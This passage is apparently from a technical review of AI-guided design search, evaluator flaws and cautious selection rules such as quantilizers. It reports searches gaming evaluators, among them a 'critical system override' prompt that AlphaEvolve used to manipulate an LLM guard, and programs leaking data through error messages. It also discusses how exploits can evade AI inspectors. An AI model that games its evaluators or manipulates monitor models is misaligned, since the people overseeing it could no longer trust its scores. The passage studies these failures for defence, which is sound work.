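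On the first try, the chance of a right program is 0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.13 = 0.559. The chance of a false pass is 0.25 × (0.58 × 0.13 + 0.42 × 0.87) = 0.110. The try fails with probability 0.75 × 0.13 = 0.0975 if the task is easy and 0.75 × 0.87 = 0.6525 if it is hard. After one failure, the chance that the task is easy has therefore dropped from 0.58 to

0.58 × 0.0975 / (0.58 × 0.0975 + 0.42 × 0.6525) = 0.17.

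Repeating the calculation gives the later tries:

| Try | Chance the task is easy | Chance of a right program | Chance of a false pass | Right programs per false pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.257 | 0.186 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.152 | 0.212 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.133 | 0.217 | 0.62 |

Another try is worth making as long as the value in the last column is larger than C. The best limit is three tries at C = 0.7, two at C = 1, one at C = 2 and zero at C = 10, where it is better not to use the model. Even when a second try is worth making, it adds little. At C = 1, it raises the expected reward from 0.449 to 0.472. The published formula for the value of each try mistakenly uses updated probabilities instead of the initial ones, but correcting it doesn't change the best limits.

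The best limit on retries is low only when C, the penalty for a false pass, is high enough. In this model the last column never falls below about 0.6, so if C is lower than that, retrying is always worthwhile. In the experiment too, the best limit was much higher for some models when C was low, especially in the Code Llama and Command families, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why these models differed from the rest. They also have no evidence on the value of C in any real deployment. A team would have to supply its own value, and the best limit depends on C more than on anything else in the calculation.

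### Retrying or picking the best of N

Many checkers compute a score and pass a design if the score clears a threshold. The team can then either retry until a design passes or use best-of-N. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out which does better on a single problem.

The answer depends on the checker's ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic"). For every threshold, the curve plots T, the share of right designs that pass, against F, the share of wrong designs that pass. A very strict threshold sits at the bottom left, where almost nothing passes, and a very lax one at the top right, where almost everything does. Allowing for right designs that fail, the ceiling becomes

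T*p* / (T*p* + F(1 − *p*)),

and the average number of tries until a pass is 1 / (T*p* + F(1 − *p*)). Only the ratio of T to F affects the ceiling. A checker that rejects half of the right designs costs extra tries but loses no accuracy, provided it also rejects half of the wrong designs it used to pass.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, retrying is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of tries. A concave curve flattens from left to right, which means that a higher score is always better evidence that a design is right. Retrying has the advantage because it stops at the first pass, leaving more tries for problems where the early designs fail, while best-of-N uses all N tries on every problem. In the example with *p* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1, retrying takes 3.6 tries on average and is right 71% of the time. Picking a passing design from a batch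 of four is right only 52% of the time, because in more than a quarter of batches nothing passes.

The gap closes as the number of tries grows, and both methods approach the same accuracy, *mp* / (*mp* + 1 − *p*). Here *m* is the slope of the ROC curve at its bottom-left corner, which is how many times more likely a right design is than a wrong one to get the very highest scores. If the curve is not concave, some high scores are weaker evidence that a design is right than lower scores are, and more sampling can then make best-of-N less accurate.

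Early results don't reliably predict that limit, because a short search depends on the opposite end of the curve. Dorner and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with the small model Qwen3-1.7B as proposer and two larger Qwen3 models as checkers. The two checkers did equally well with few samples but differed with more. A team that compares checkers in a small trial may therefore find no difference and choose the wrong one for a long search. Retrying also takes an unpredictable amount of time and is hard to run in parallel, which the theorem doesn't account for.

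### Guided search in mathematics

A checker can also evaluate a solution before it is finished. In February 2025, Yu, Li and Wang, in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared plain repeated sampling with a search that scores partial solutions after every step and extends only the most promising. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B to propose solutions to problems from GSM8K and the harder benchmark MATH. One kind of evaluator estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct.

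Guided search lost its lead over plain sampling as the number of samples grew. On GSM8K, search with the step-judging evaluator led by more than 20 percentage points at one sample, but was behind at 16 and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search with the other evaluator fell behind at only four samples and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The deficit was largest on the hardest problems. With DeepSeekMath and that second evaluator, guided search trailed at 32 samples by 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 24 on the hardest.

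The fault here is wrongly rejecting good candidates rather than passing bad ones. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches that Yu and colleagues examined, a partial solution that could have led to the right answer existed at every step, but at some step the evaluator ranked all such solutions too low and the search dropped them. A team that retries can recover from a wrongly rejected design by making another, but a search that prunes as it goes loses every solution it would have built from the rejected one.

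The result is weaker evidence about the answer a user would receive, because Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the samples was right. Somebody still has to pick out the right sample, which can be harder than generating it. Iyengar reports that for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, at least one sample was right on 98% of problems, but a majority vote chose the right answer on only about 43%.

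### How far a stricter checker raises the ceiling

The natural reply to all this is to build a better checker. It is a good reply, as the ceiling formula shows:

| False-pass rate *f* | Accepted design right, *p* = 0.2 | Average tries | Accepted design right, *p* = 0.01 | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 3.6 | 9% | 9 |
| 0.01 | 96% | 4.8 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 5.0 | 91% | 91 |

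Cutting *f* by a factor of 100 multiplies the odds that an accepted design is right by 100. That is enough even for the enzyme team, though it would need ten times as many tries. As a rule of thumb, a pass is good evidence that a design is right only when *f* is well below *p*. *T1* (2025) proves a related result, that best-of-N accuracy rises as the checker rejects more wrong answers, in a simple setting where the proposer is right half the time.

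The table assumes that the stricter checker still passes every right design. Raising a threshold usually rejects some right designs too, which is harmful when few tries are available. Iyengar gives an example from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. When an AI agent had one attempt at each bug, discarding fixes that an AI judge scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

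Running more checkers doesn't guarantee a lower *f* either. If three checkers each pass 10% of wrong designs and their errors are independent, all three will pass only one wrong design in 1,000. But errors can overlap. Iyengar looked at eight AI judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing a single judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by 3%, and left the average ceiling unchanged. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the average ceiling from 57% to 64%.

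## How searches exploit flaws in their evaluators

Evolutionary search keeps editing the programs that scored well. If a program scored well because of a flaw in the evaluator, it becomes a parent, and most of its offspring exploit the same flaw. When a team instead retries from scratch, one false pass doesn't make the next one more likely.

Suppose about one in 1,000 independent proposals uses a loophole that gives it a top score (the figures here are invented). An evolutionary search might find the loophole after 500 proposals and then edit only programs that use it. If nine in ten edits leave the loophole intact, about 450 of the next 500 proposals will use it too. Later edits can also make the exploit worse, because the search keeps any change that raises the false score.

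Chance errors are harder for a search to exploit than loopholes, which can earn false scores repeatedly. Chance errors are scattered across unrelated designs, and editing a design that was overrated by chance often removes the error.

### Five kinds of flaw

A simulator calculates only the physical effects its programmers included. A program that traces sunlight but doesn't model weight can therefore give a high score to solar panels hanging in mid-air.

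Searches can also exploit numerical approximations. Computers round numbers and test continuous shapes at a limited number of points, so a design can break a rule between those points, or by less than the rounding error, without being caught.

An evaluator can also fail to test a property that its designers assumed would hold. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide what a language model keeps in its working memory when space runs short. The evaluator didn't check that a rule kept only the permitted amount, and the search found a program that exploited the omission. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), an evolutionary search rewrote the software around an AI coding agent. One variant scored a perfect 100 on 30 secure-coding tasks, up from 46.7 for the original software, but the code it produced was not secure.

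Some evaluators rely on figures that the design itself supplies. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), an AlphaEvolve user describes a program that defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever value the program's code returns. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including game-playing agents that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game, which made them appear to succeed. Dharna and colleagues chose the accounts for their interest, so the collection shows that such behaviour happens but not how often.

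A learned evaluator can be wrong about designs unlike its training data, as the WingBench model often was about wings whose simulations fail. Fixed test cases can similarly miss flaws that appear only on other inputs. *AIChilles* (2026) examined evolved programs that assign AI models to processors and found one whose rules suited the benchmark's workloads. Those rules relied on assumptions outside the original objective, and the older human-written program was in some ways more robust. Georgiev and colleagues saw a similar problem with a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They tested AlphaEvolve's programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, and one resulting program was optimal on all of those grids but inconsistent on other sizes.

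### Solar panels that floated

Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) give the fullest account of a search exploiting a physical simulator in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*. They wanted arrangements of solar panels that collect more energy than a flat panel on the same area of roof. A flat panel does badly when the sun is low. At 7 a.m. on midsummer's day in Boston, it captures barely a third of the available direct sunlight. A 2012 study by Bernardi and colleagues had shown that upright structures can do much better, and its "open cube", with a floor and four walls, was the human design they wanted to beat.

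The proposer was a language model that repeatedly rewrote a program, and the program produced a list of triangular panels. The evaluator was the 2012 study's own simulator, with a few small errors corrected. It simulates one June day in six-minute steps. At each step it divides the panels into small cells and traces a line from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If another panel crosses the line, the cell is in shade. The simulator then adds up the light the cells absorb, including light reflected once from other panels.

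The first searches returned structures that scored about four times as high as the flat panel. Some of their panels floated unsupported near the top of the permitted space, and light passed underneath. Google's coding agent Antigravity identified the problem and proposed a fix. The new code starts from the panels that touch the ground and moves from panel to panel through shared corners. If it can't reach every panel, the structure receives a heavy penalty. This rules out free-floating tiers but doesn't test strength, so a large tier that touches the rest of the structure at a single corner would pass.

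After that repair, the search found high-scoring designs with slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator checks for shade only along separate lines and uses rounded numbers, so it failed to detect solid panels across very small gaps. In the simulation, several panels could then collect the same light without shading one another. Brenner and colleagues added penalties for overlap. The search also placed panels outside the permitted space to avoid shadows altogether, so the researchers enforced the boundary.

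After these repairs, the best design with the same panel area as the open cube was a box open to the south with a dividing wall down the middle. It collected 2.3 times as much energy as the flat panel and 2.9% more than the open cube. Another design collected 89% of the open cube's energy with 40% less panel area.

The 2.9% gain is a simulated result for one day of direct sunlight, and Brenner and colleagues report no measurements on a built structure. The same simulator had already given large false scores for at least three reasons, so a small remaining flaw could account for a gain of this size. The searches also seem to have been incomplete. When Brenner and colleagues allowed four times as much panel area, the best design scored slightly lower. They suggest that this may reflect a physical limit, but any structure that fits the smaller allowance also fits the larger one, so the second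 search must have missed a better design.

### How exploits inflated reported gains

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show how exploits can distort a comparison between search methods. They tested whether evolution beats asking a language model for many unrelated programs. Their data came from 600 runs of 200 rounds each, with 40 runs for each combination of three evolutionary methods and five tasks. They measured computing effort in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write.

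Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput, but its scorer accepted a schedule that contained only three of them. The program that produced this schedule scored five times as high as the best program from independent sampling. In the worst run on this task, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

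Oved and colleagues reran the leading programs and checked directly whether they had done the work. In the table, the advantage is the best score from evolution divided by the best score from independent sampling.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 | Largest advantage falls from 5.06 to 1.02 |
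| Cloudcast (planning data transfers) | No data sent | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | A false price | 2 of 113 | One method's advantage falls from 1.08 to 1.05 |
| PRISM (serving language models) | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 | None, as a filter had already excluded these programs |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |

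The exploit ranked first at the end of only three of the 120 scheduling runs, but those three were enough to create the largest advantage in the study. Researchers often report the best result from many runs, and if even one run exploits the evaluator successfully, its result is likely to be the best.

The false prices were harder to catch. Cloudcast's simulator calculated a plan's cost from network data submitted by the program instead of from the original network. Running the program again produced the same false price. Oved and colleagues found the problem only when they compared the two networks.

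Unequal token use also inflated evolution's apparent advantage. An evolutionary proposal uses nearly six times as many tokens as an independent one on average, because its prompt includes earlier programs. With equal numbers of tokens and the exploits removed, evolution was ahead by 5% or less, or slightly behind, in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23% to 28%. These figures are for gpt-5-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average lead on the three computing tasks was 30% after the same audits, so its real advantage depends on the model as well as the task.

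### AlphaEvolve and mathematical verifiers

Searches can exploit evaluators even in mathematics. A computer can often check an answer exactly, but many evaluators use approximations to save time. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the problem setup instead of genuine solutions.

Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit a flaw in its evaluator on the first problem they tried, which asks how large a certain integral involving a function and a shifted copy of itself can be kept. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that the integration method handled badly, and these received impossibly high scores. The error was easy to recognise because mathematicians had already proved that the true value can't exceed 0.411. Georgiev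 and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions, made of flat pieces of fixed width. This restriction worked well on similar problems, but they have not gone back to the original one.

In another problem, the score depends on the last point at which a function changes sign. Georgiev and colleagues wrote a fast verifier, which they call "leaky", that used ordinary rounded numbers, and a slower one that used exact fractions. For a related problem about packing spheres, they needed exact fractions and extra digits of precision to define the verifier at all. Exact arithmetic prevents rounding errors from hiding a violation.

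Approximate scores can also be safe if a theorem guarantees that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, where the previous record was 592. The spheres overlapped slightly at the computed positions, but the overlaps were small enough to prove that an arrangement with no overlaps exists nearby.

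A puzzle about moving furniture gives an idea of how much a strict verifier lowers a design's score. The aim is to find the largest solid object that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different directions. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of small movements, so Georgiev and colleagues instead divided the object into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. By this count, AlphaEvolve's object has a volume of at least 1.81, compared with an ordinary estimate of 1.84. The strict figure is still higher than the 1.77 estimated for the best earlier candidate.

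Evaluators that contain a language model were easier to manipulate. In one game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. They could send simple questions to a cheap language model that had been given the function and instructed never to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found wordings that sometimes made the model state the formula, and the best programs then specialised in triggering this quickly. Georgiev and colleagues restricted the model to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This worked better, but the model often gave wrong answers, which made the evaluator noisy.

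In a logic puzzle, three cheap language models played guards who lie or tell the truth according to set rules. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the models made errors interpreting the complicated questions. Later versions reworded the questions, and the final one won the full $110 by including a "critical system override" that ordered the guard to tell the truth. The evaluator had scored a correct strategy too low, and the search raised the score by breaking the puzzle's rules.

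### How well the repairs work

The case for exact arithmetic is strong because its guarantee is mathematical, but it addresses only numerical errors. A numerically exact solar simulator would still accept floating panels if it had no rule requiring panels to be attached to something.

Another fix is to restrict what the search may edit. *RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark of geometry problems, allows evolution to change only four functions. Separate, fixed code tracks resources and, at the end, recalculates every candidate's score from the points themselves. This should prevent false self-reported scores. Oved and colleagues had two mathematical tasks that validated the program's output, and these had no invalid winners in 240 runs. This suggests that recalculation helps, but it is not conclusive because those tasks also differ from the computing tasks in other ways.

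Software has to enforce the restriction. In the search for memory rules, the researchers marked some code as off limits, but the tool that applied the edits ignored the markers, and its standard prompt didn't mention them. A later program changed the locked code and got a false score. The researchers discarded that program and reported an earlier one from the same run.

A second AI can inspect candidates for exploits. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a separate agent reads the code of each program that passes evaluation, and any program it flags can't become a parent. This can stop an exploit before it spreads to later programs. AlphaEvolve users had a critique agent look for common loopholes before each search began. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that the agent found these effectively, but that new exploits still commonly appeared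 during the search. *Evo-Bench* (2026) used an AI to read complete records of every run, because simple pattern matching was unreliable. The researchers then set the scores of the affected trials it identified to zero.

These reports show that AI inspectors catch some exploits, but we can't tell from the number caught how many got through. An inspector is also an evaluator, so the search can select for programs that get past it. If the inspector catches 95% of exploits and the search produces 100 different versions of one, about five will pass and can become parents. Their offspring are likely to share whatever made the exploit hard to detect. AlphaEvolve's success with the puzzle guards shows that a search can find wording that manipulates a language model, even without access to the model's internals.

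Repeated patching is the most common approach, and the solar case is the best evidence for it. Each repair removed a real exploit, and the final designs look physically plausible. But the search after each repair might find another flaw, and the process stopped when the team no longer saw anything wrong. Patching therefore depends on someone recognising the exploit, and a slightly wrong price is harder to notice than floating panels in a picture.

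People can also mistake a discovery for an exploit. Dharna and colleagues mention experiments, proposed by automated discovery algorithms, that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results contradicted the answer Georgiev and colleagues expected. Their expectation was wrong because they had overlooked a consequence of the requirement that the roots add up to zero. Another mathematician has since proved the inequalities they conjectured from the new results. If they had patched the evaluator to enforce their original expectation, they would have lost the discovery.

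### When a search leaves a loophole alone

A search doesn't always use the loopholes available to it. *AgenticEvolve* (October 2026) reports an audit of 90 runs in which language-model agents designed problem-solving rules, along with 13 earlier attempts. When a program crashed, the model received the full error report. In 120 of the 131 failed evaluations, it showed where the evaluator's file was stored. The audit found no program that used that location or read files outside its own folder, and the models' recorded reasoning never mentioned the evaluator's file.

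In two runs, programs also used the error reports to extract information from the evaluation by failing deliberately. One program first tested whether its error messages would come back. It then tried about 150 rules on data it had generated itself and put the resulting rankings in an error message. The other program used an error message to return its internal counters. Neither program obtained any hidden test data.

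None of the 90 runs tried to use the evaluator's file, but this is reassuring only for the models and tasks in those runs, and 90 runs are too few to rule out a rare exploit. The scheduling exploit that Oved and colleagues found was the winning design in only 2.5% of runs, yet it produced a fivefold false advantage. If each of the 90 runs had a 2.5% chance of trying to use the evaluator's file, there would be about a 10% chance that none did. Similarly, Oved and colleagues found no scheduling exploit among the 118 Gemini 2.5 Flash winners they checked, but if the exploit rate were 2.5%, that result would occur about 5% of the time.

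## Limiting how hard the search selects

Patching an evaluator helps only with known flaws. A team can get some protection against unknown ones by limiting how much it relies on the scores when choosing what to build. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a limit, the *quantilizer*, in a 2016 workshop paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer draws a design at random from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, ranked by score, whereas a maximiser takes the design with the highest score.

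### The bound on harm

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the quantilizer using a threshold, the lowest score that a design drawn from the proposer exceeds with probability at most *q*. The quantilizer discards designs that score below the threshold and samples from the rest in proportion to how often the proposer produces each one.

Let P(*x*) be the probability that the proposer produces design *x*, and let *h*(*x*) be the harm that *x* would do, which is never below zero. The top fraction has a total probability of *q*, so each design in it gets a selection probability Q(*x*) of P(*x*)/*q*, and every other design gets zero. No design's selection probability is therefore above P(*x*)/*q*. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all designs gives

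Σ Q(*x*)*h*(*x*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ P(*x*)*h*(*x*).

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. If one design in a million from the proposer is harmful and *q* is 1%, the chance of selecting a harmful design is at most one in 10,000. The chance is that high only if every harmful design scores in the top 1%.

The proof assumes nothing about the evaluator, so it holds for heavy-tailed errors and even for an evaluator that gives its highest scores to the most harmful designs. A maximiser has no such protection, because it may select the same design every time, even one that the proposer produces only once in a trillion draws.

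Limiting how hard the search selects gives up some value when the evaluator has no bug. In the worked example with normally distributed values and errors, the highest-scored of 10,000 designs is worth 2.7 on average, while a random design from the top 1% is worth 1.9. But if the evaluator has the bug that adds 10 points to one design in 1,000, the highest-scored design is worth only 1.1. A random design from the top 1% is still worth 1.7, because buggy scores make up only a tenth of that group.

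### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among rules that limit harm in this way. Suppose a team knows that the base distribution's expected harm is at most *c*, but not which designs cause it. If a rule selects some design more than 1/*q* times as often as the proposer produces it, all the harm might come from that design, and the expected harm could exceed *c*/*q*. To guarantee that expected harm is at most *c*/*q*, a rule must therefore keep every design's selection probability at or below P(*x*)/*q*. The quantilizer gets the highest average score under that cap by giving the highest-scored design the maximum probability, then the next, until the probabilities add up to one.

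The theorem assumes that the team knows nothing about which designs are harmful. A team that knows which kinds of designs are dangerous can exclude them and do better. The theorem also assumes that harm is never below zero. If unmeasured effects could be good as well as bad, large harms and large benefits could cancel out in the average, and selection could keep the harms and drop the benefits. Finally, the rule is optimal for the evaluator's score, which may not be true quality.

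### Picking the best of n

A similar bound applies to best-of-*n*. It can select a design *x* only if at least one of its *n* independent draws produced *x*, which has probability at most *n*P(*x*). The expected harm is therefore at most *n* times the base harm. Best-of-100 has the same guarantee as a 1% quantilizer but a slightly lower average score (3.5 against 3.8 in the worked example).

Suppose one in a million of the enzyme team's variants is harmful. If the team makes only the highest-scored of its 10,000 variants, the chance that it is harmful is at most one in 100. Picking one of the top 100 at random lowers that upper bound to one in 10,000. But if the team makes all 100 to check them, the upper bound on the chance of making a harmful one is again one in 100. Random selection therefore protects a team much less when it builds the whole top fraction than when it builds one design.

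The best-of-*n* bound also requires independent draws from the base distribution. In an evolutionary search, each proposal depends on earlier scores, so the number of programs gives no bound on harm.

### Measuring how far selection moves the distribution

The KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues used to measure the amount of selection, is

KL = Σ Q(*x*) ln(Q(*x*)/P(*x*)).

KL divergence averages, over the selected designs, the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each one. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every design it keeps by 1/*q*, so its KL divergence is ln(1/*q*), or 4.6 when *q* is 1%.

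*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula Gao and colleagues used for the KL divergence of best-of-*n*, ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, is only an upper bound. The true value can be much lower if the proposer repeats designs. If it makes only two designs, equally often, the KL divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, for any *n*.

The same paper shows that, on the evaluator's own score, the best of *n* designs beats a single fresh draw at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time. That limit is 99% for *n* = 100, so raising *n* to 1,000 increases it by less than one percentage point, while the bound on harm grows tenfold.

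A selection rule with a small KL divergence from the base distribution can still do a lot of harm, because KL divergence averages the logarithms of probability ratios. Suppose a rule follows the base distribution 99% of the time and otherwise picks one particular design that the proposer makes once in a trillion draws. The KL divergence is only about 0.22, but the rule makes that design ten billion times as likely.

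The chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ Q(*x*)²/P(*x*) − 1, is much more sensitive to such cases. It is about 100 million for this rule and 99 for a 1% quantilizer. Keeping it small also limits over-prediction. In a bound that Hsu and colleagues use, the average error on selected designs is at most √(1 + χ²) times the evaluator's root-mean-square error on the base distribution, or 10 times for a 1% quantilizer.

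### Objections to the quantilizer

The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's harm, so it is useful only if that harm is very small. MIRI's summary suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. People have long experience of what other people do, but nobody has comparable experience of the designs a new AI system proposes.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, discusses this problem for a language model prompted to answer as a good person who wants to accomplish a task. Asking for an unusually capable person makes both useful answers and serious accidents more likely. For example, the model might play a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics easier. Selecting hard on score then favours outputs the model rarely produces, and some of these might come from it playing a deceptive AI that pretends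 to be a good biologist. The essay concludes that quantilizing adds little, because whatever makes a quantilizer more powerful than the underlying model also makes it more dangerous.

One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximisers when the base distribution is already safe and the task needs only mild selection, not to make generative models safer. That is a fair reading of the theorem, but a design team would still have to show that its proposer is safe. If 100 random designs all pass their checks, the team can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% are bad. A 1% quantilizer could turn that 3% into 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need about three million checks with no failures, or outside knowledge such as a long record of safe use of similar enzymes.

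The computing that quantilizing requires is a weaker objection in design search, where generating and scoring proposals usually takes few resources compared with real checks. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that quantilizing needs many samples for a modest gain, and suggests that a larger model may be a better use of the computing. A commenter suggested training a second model on the selected outputs, so that further samples would take little computing.

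That remedy makes repeated selection more dangerous. If a team keeps the top 10% of designs and trains a new proposer to reproduce them, the new proposer can make a harmful design up to 10 times as likely as the previous one did. Each round looks mild, but after three rounds the harmful design can be up to 1,000 times as likely as it was under the first proposer.

Separate campaigns that all start from the original base distribution are safer, but their risks still add up. A hundred campaigns, each with a bound of one in 10,000, have a combined bound of one in 100. To keep the combined bound at one in 10,000, each campaign would need a bound of one in a million, which is the base rate and so allows no selection.

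Harm can also come from a combination of designs. Suppose three parts are dangerous only together, and the proposer produces each part once in 10,000 draws. Three campaigns that picked designs at random would produce all three parts once in a trillion attempts. A 1% quantilizer can multiply the probability of each campaign's part by 100, so the combined rate could rise to one in a million. MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Treating the whole series as a single choice would restore the 1/*q* bound, but proposing and scoring entire series of designs is seldom practical.

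Finally, the cap applies to excellent designs as much as to harmful ones. If one design in a million is a breakthrough, a 1% quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it on each attempt. This is a serious loss for a team that wants the best possible design, but it matters less if the team only needs one that is good enough. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a random pick from the enzyme team's top 100 is good about 27% of the time, compared with about 70% for the highest-scored variant. The team can draw again after a failed check, but each extra draw is another chance of picking a harmful design.

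### Softer selection rules

A quantilizer treats every design above its threshold alike. Several newer rules instead give higher-scoring designs a greater chance of selection. *Soft best-of-N* scores N candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/λ). Raising λ moves it from behaving like ordinary best-of-N to choosing nearly at random. A more cautious rule, *inference-time pessimism*, comes from penalising the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. Its weights rise linearly with the score, as 1 + score/λ in the version that Hsu and colleagues use.

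The choice of rule makes a great difference when one candidate scores well above the rest. Suppose one design scores 1, another 999 score 0.5, and λ is 0.1. Ordinary best-of-N always picks the top design, soft best-of-N picks it 13% of the time, and the straight-line rule picks it 0.2% of the time. The straight-line rule therefore almost always avoids a design whose high score is an error, but it also almost always misses a real breakthrough.

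Hsu and colleagues therefore propose Best-of-Tails, which adapts the rule to each question. It uses the highest scores to estimate how many candidates lie near the maximum. It moves towards the more cautious straight-line rule when many do, and towards soft best-of-N when high scores are rare, because a cautious rule would seldom pick the rare good answer.

The tests covered school and competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. Three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters proposed answers, four reward models scored them, and the search width ranged from 1 to 1,024. As the search widened, accuracy under ordinary and soft best-of-N typically rose and then fell, even though the scores kept rising. The straight-line rule prevented the fall but stopped improving early, so it missed gains when the evaluator was reliable. Best-of-Tails reached higher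 peak accuracy than the straight-line rule and also avoided the decline.

These tests support the complaint that caution can suppress useful exploration, but they are weaker support for using the adaptive rule in a design campaign. Best-of-Tails compares each question's scores with the median across a set of questions, and a team working on one enzyme has no such set. Its estimate can also be noisy with fewer than 50 candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-N but first lowers the scores of atypical answers, which applies the caution to the evaluator instead of the selection rule.

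Stopping early is simpler than any of these rules, but the scores alone don't show where to stop. In the worked example, cutting the search from 10,000 candidates to 1,000 lowers the winner's true value from 2.7 to 2.3 and reduces the bound on harm by a factor of ten. Hsu and colleagues suggest deciding when to stop sampling separately for each question, but leave this to future work.

### Choosing search settings with held-out measurements

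Real measurements can show which settings are too aggressive. *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design* (Fannjiang and Park, 2025) gives a method for choosing among a fixed set of settings. The design team first defines success, for example as at least 10% of the designs exceeding a threshold, and sets aside some measured designs that it hasn't used to train the evaluator. The method then uses these measurements to test whether each setting would produce a successful batch, before the team makes any of the new designs.

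The estimate for each setting is the evaluator's average prediction for the designs that the setting produces, corrected using the evaluator's errors on the held-out designs. Each error is weighted by the *density ratio*, which is how many times more likely the setting is to produce that design than the process that generated the held-out data. Errors on designs like the proposed ones therefore count most. If the evaluator predicts an average of 1.5, but the weighted errors show that it overrates such designs by 0.7, the estimate is 0.8.

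A team that tries many settings could pick one whose estimate is too high by luck. The method guards against this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of settings. With 101 settings and a permitted error rate of 10%, each setting must pass a test at about the 0.1% level. The method may accept no settings, but if the density ratios are known exactly, there is at least a 90% chance that every setting it does accept is successful.

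Fannjiang and Park tested this on GB1, a protein that binds to antibodies, using an existing dataset with the measured binding of all 160,000 variants at four positions. Their settings were 101 values of a "temperature" that controls how hard the search selects. A low temperature concentrates the designs on high predictions, far from the training data. They trained the evaluator on 5,000 measurements, held out another 5,000, and set various targets for average binding.

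Their method kept its error rate below 10% at every level. For most levels, a comparison method that treated the predictions as correct chose at least one failing setting in every trial, even though its evaluator had trained on all 10,000 measurements. On this task, half the data was more useful for catching errors than for training. As the levels approached the top of the range, however, their method more often chose no setting.

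The guarantee is weaker when the team has to estimate the density ratios. In a second simulated task, designing 50-letter RNA strands, Fannjiang and Park estimated the ratios for 78 combinations of search method, setting and evaluator. The error rate exceeded 10% for all but the easiest targets, though the choices that failed usually missed the target only slightly.

Hard selection also leaves less usable held-out data. If a setting draws only from the top 1% of the distribution that supplied the measurements, about 50 of 5,000 held-out designs carry any weight. Of the enzyme team's 100 random checks, about one would. The method therefore best suits teams that already have thousands of measurements. Its guarantee covers the average or the share of good designs in a batch, so the batch could still contain a rare harmful design.

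### A wide search that lost after full training

*Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov, 2026) compared a very wide search with very narrow ones. The designs were short programs that alter training images, for instance by cropping or recolouring them, so that an image classifier learns better. The evaluator was the classifier's accuracy after one epoch (one pass through the training images), and the real check was its accuracy after 20 epochs.

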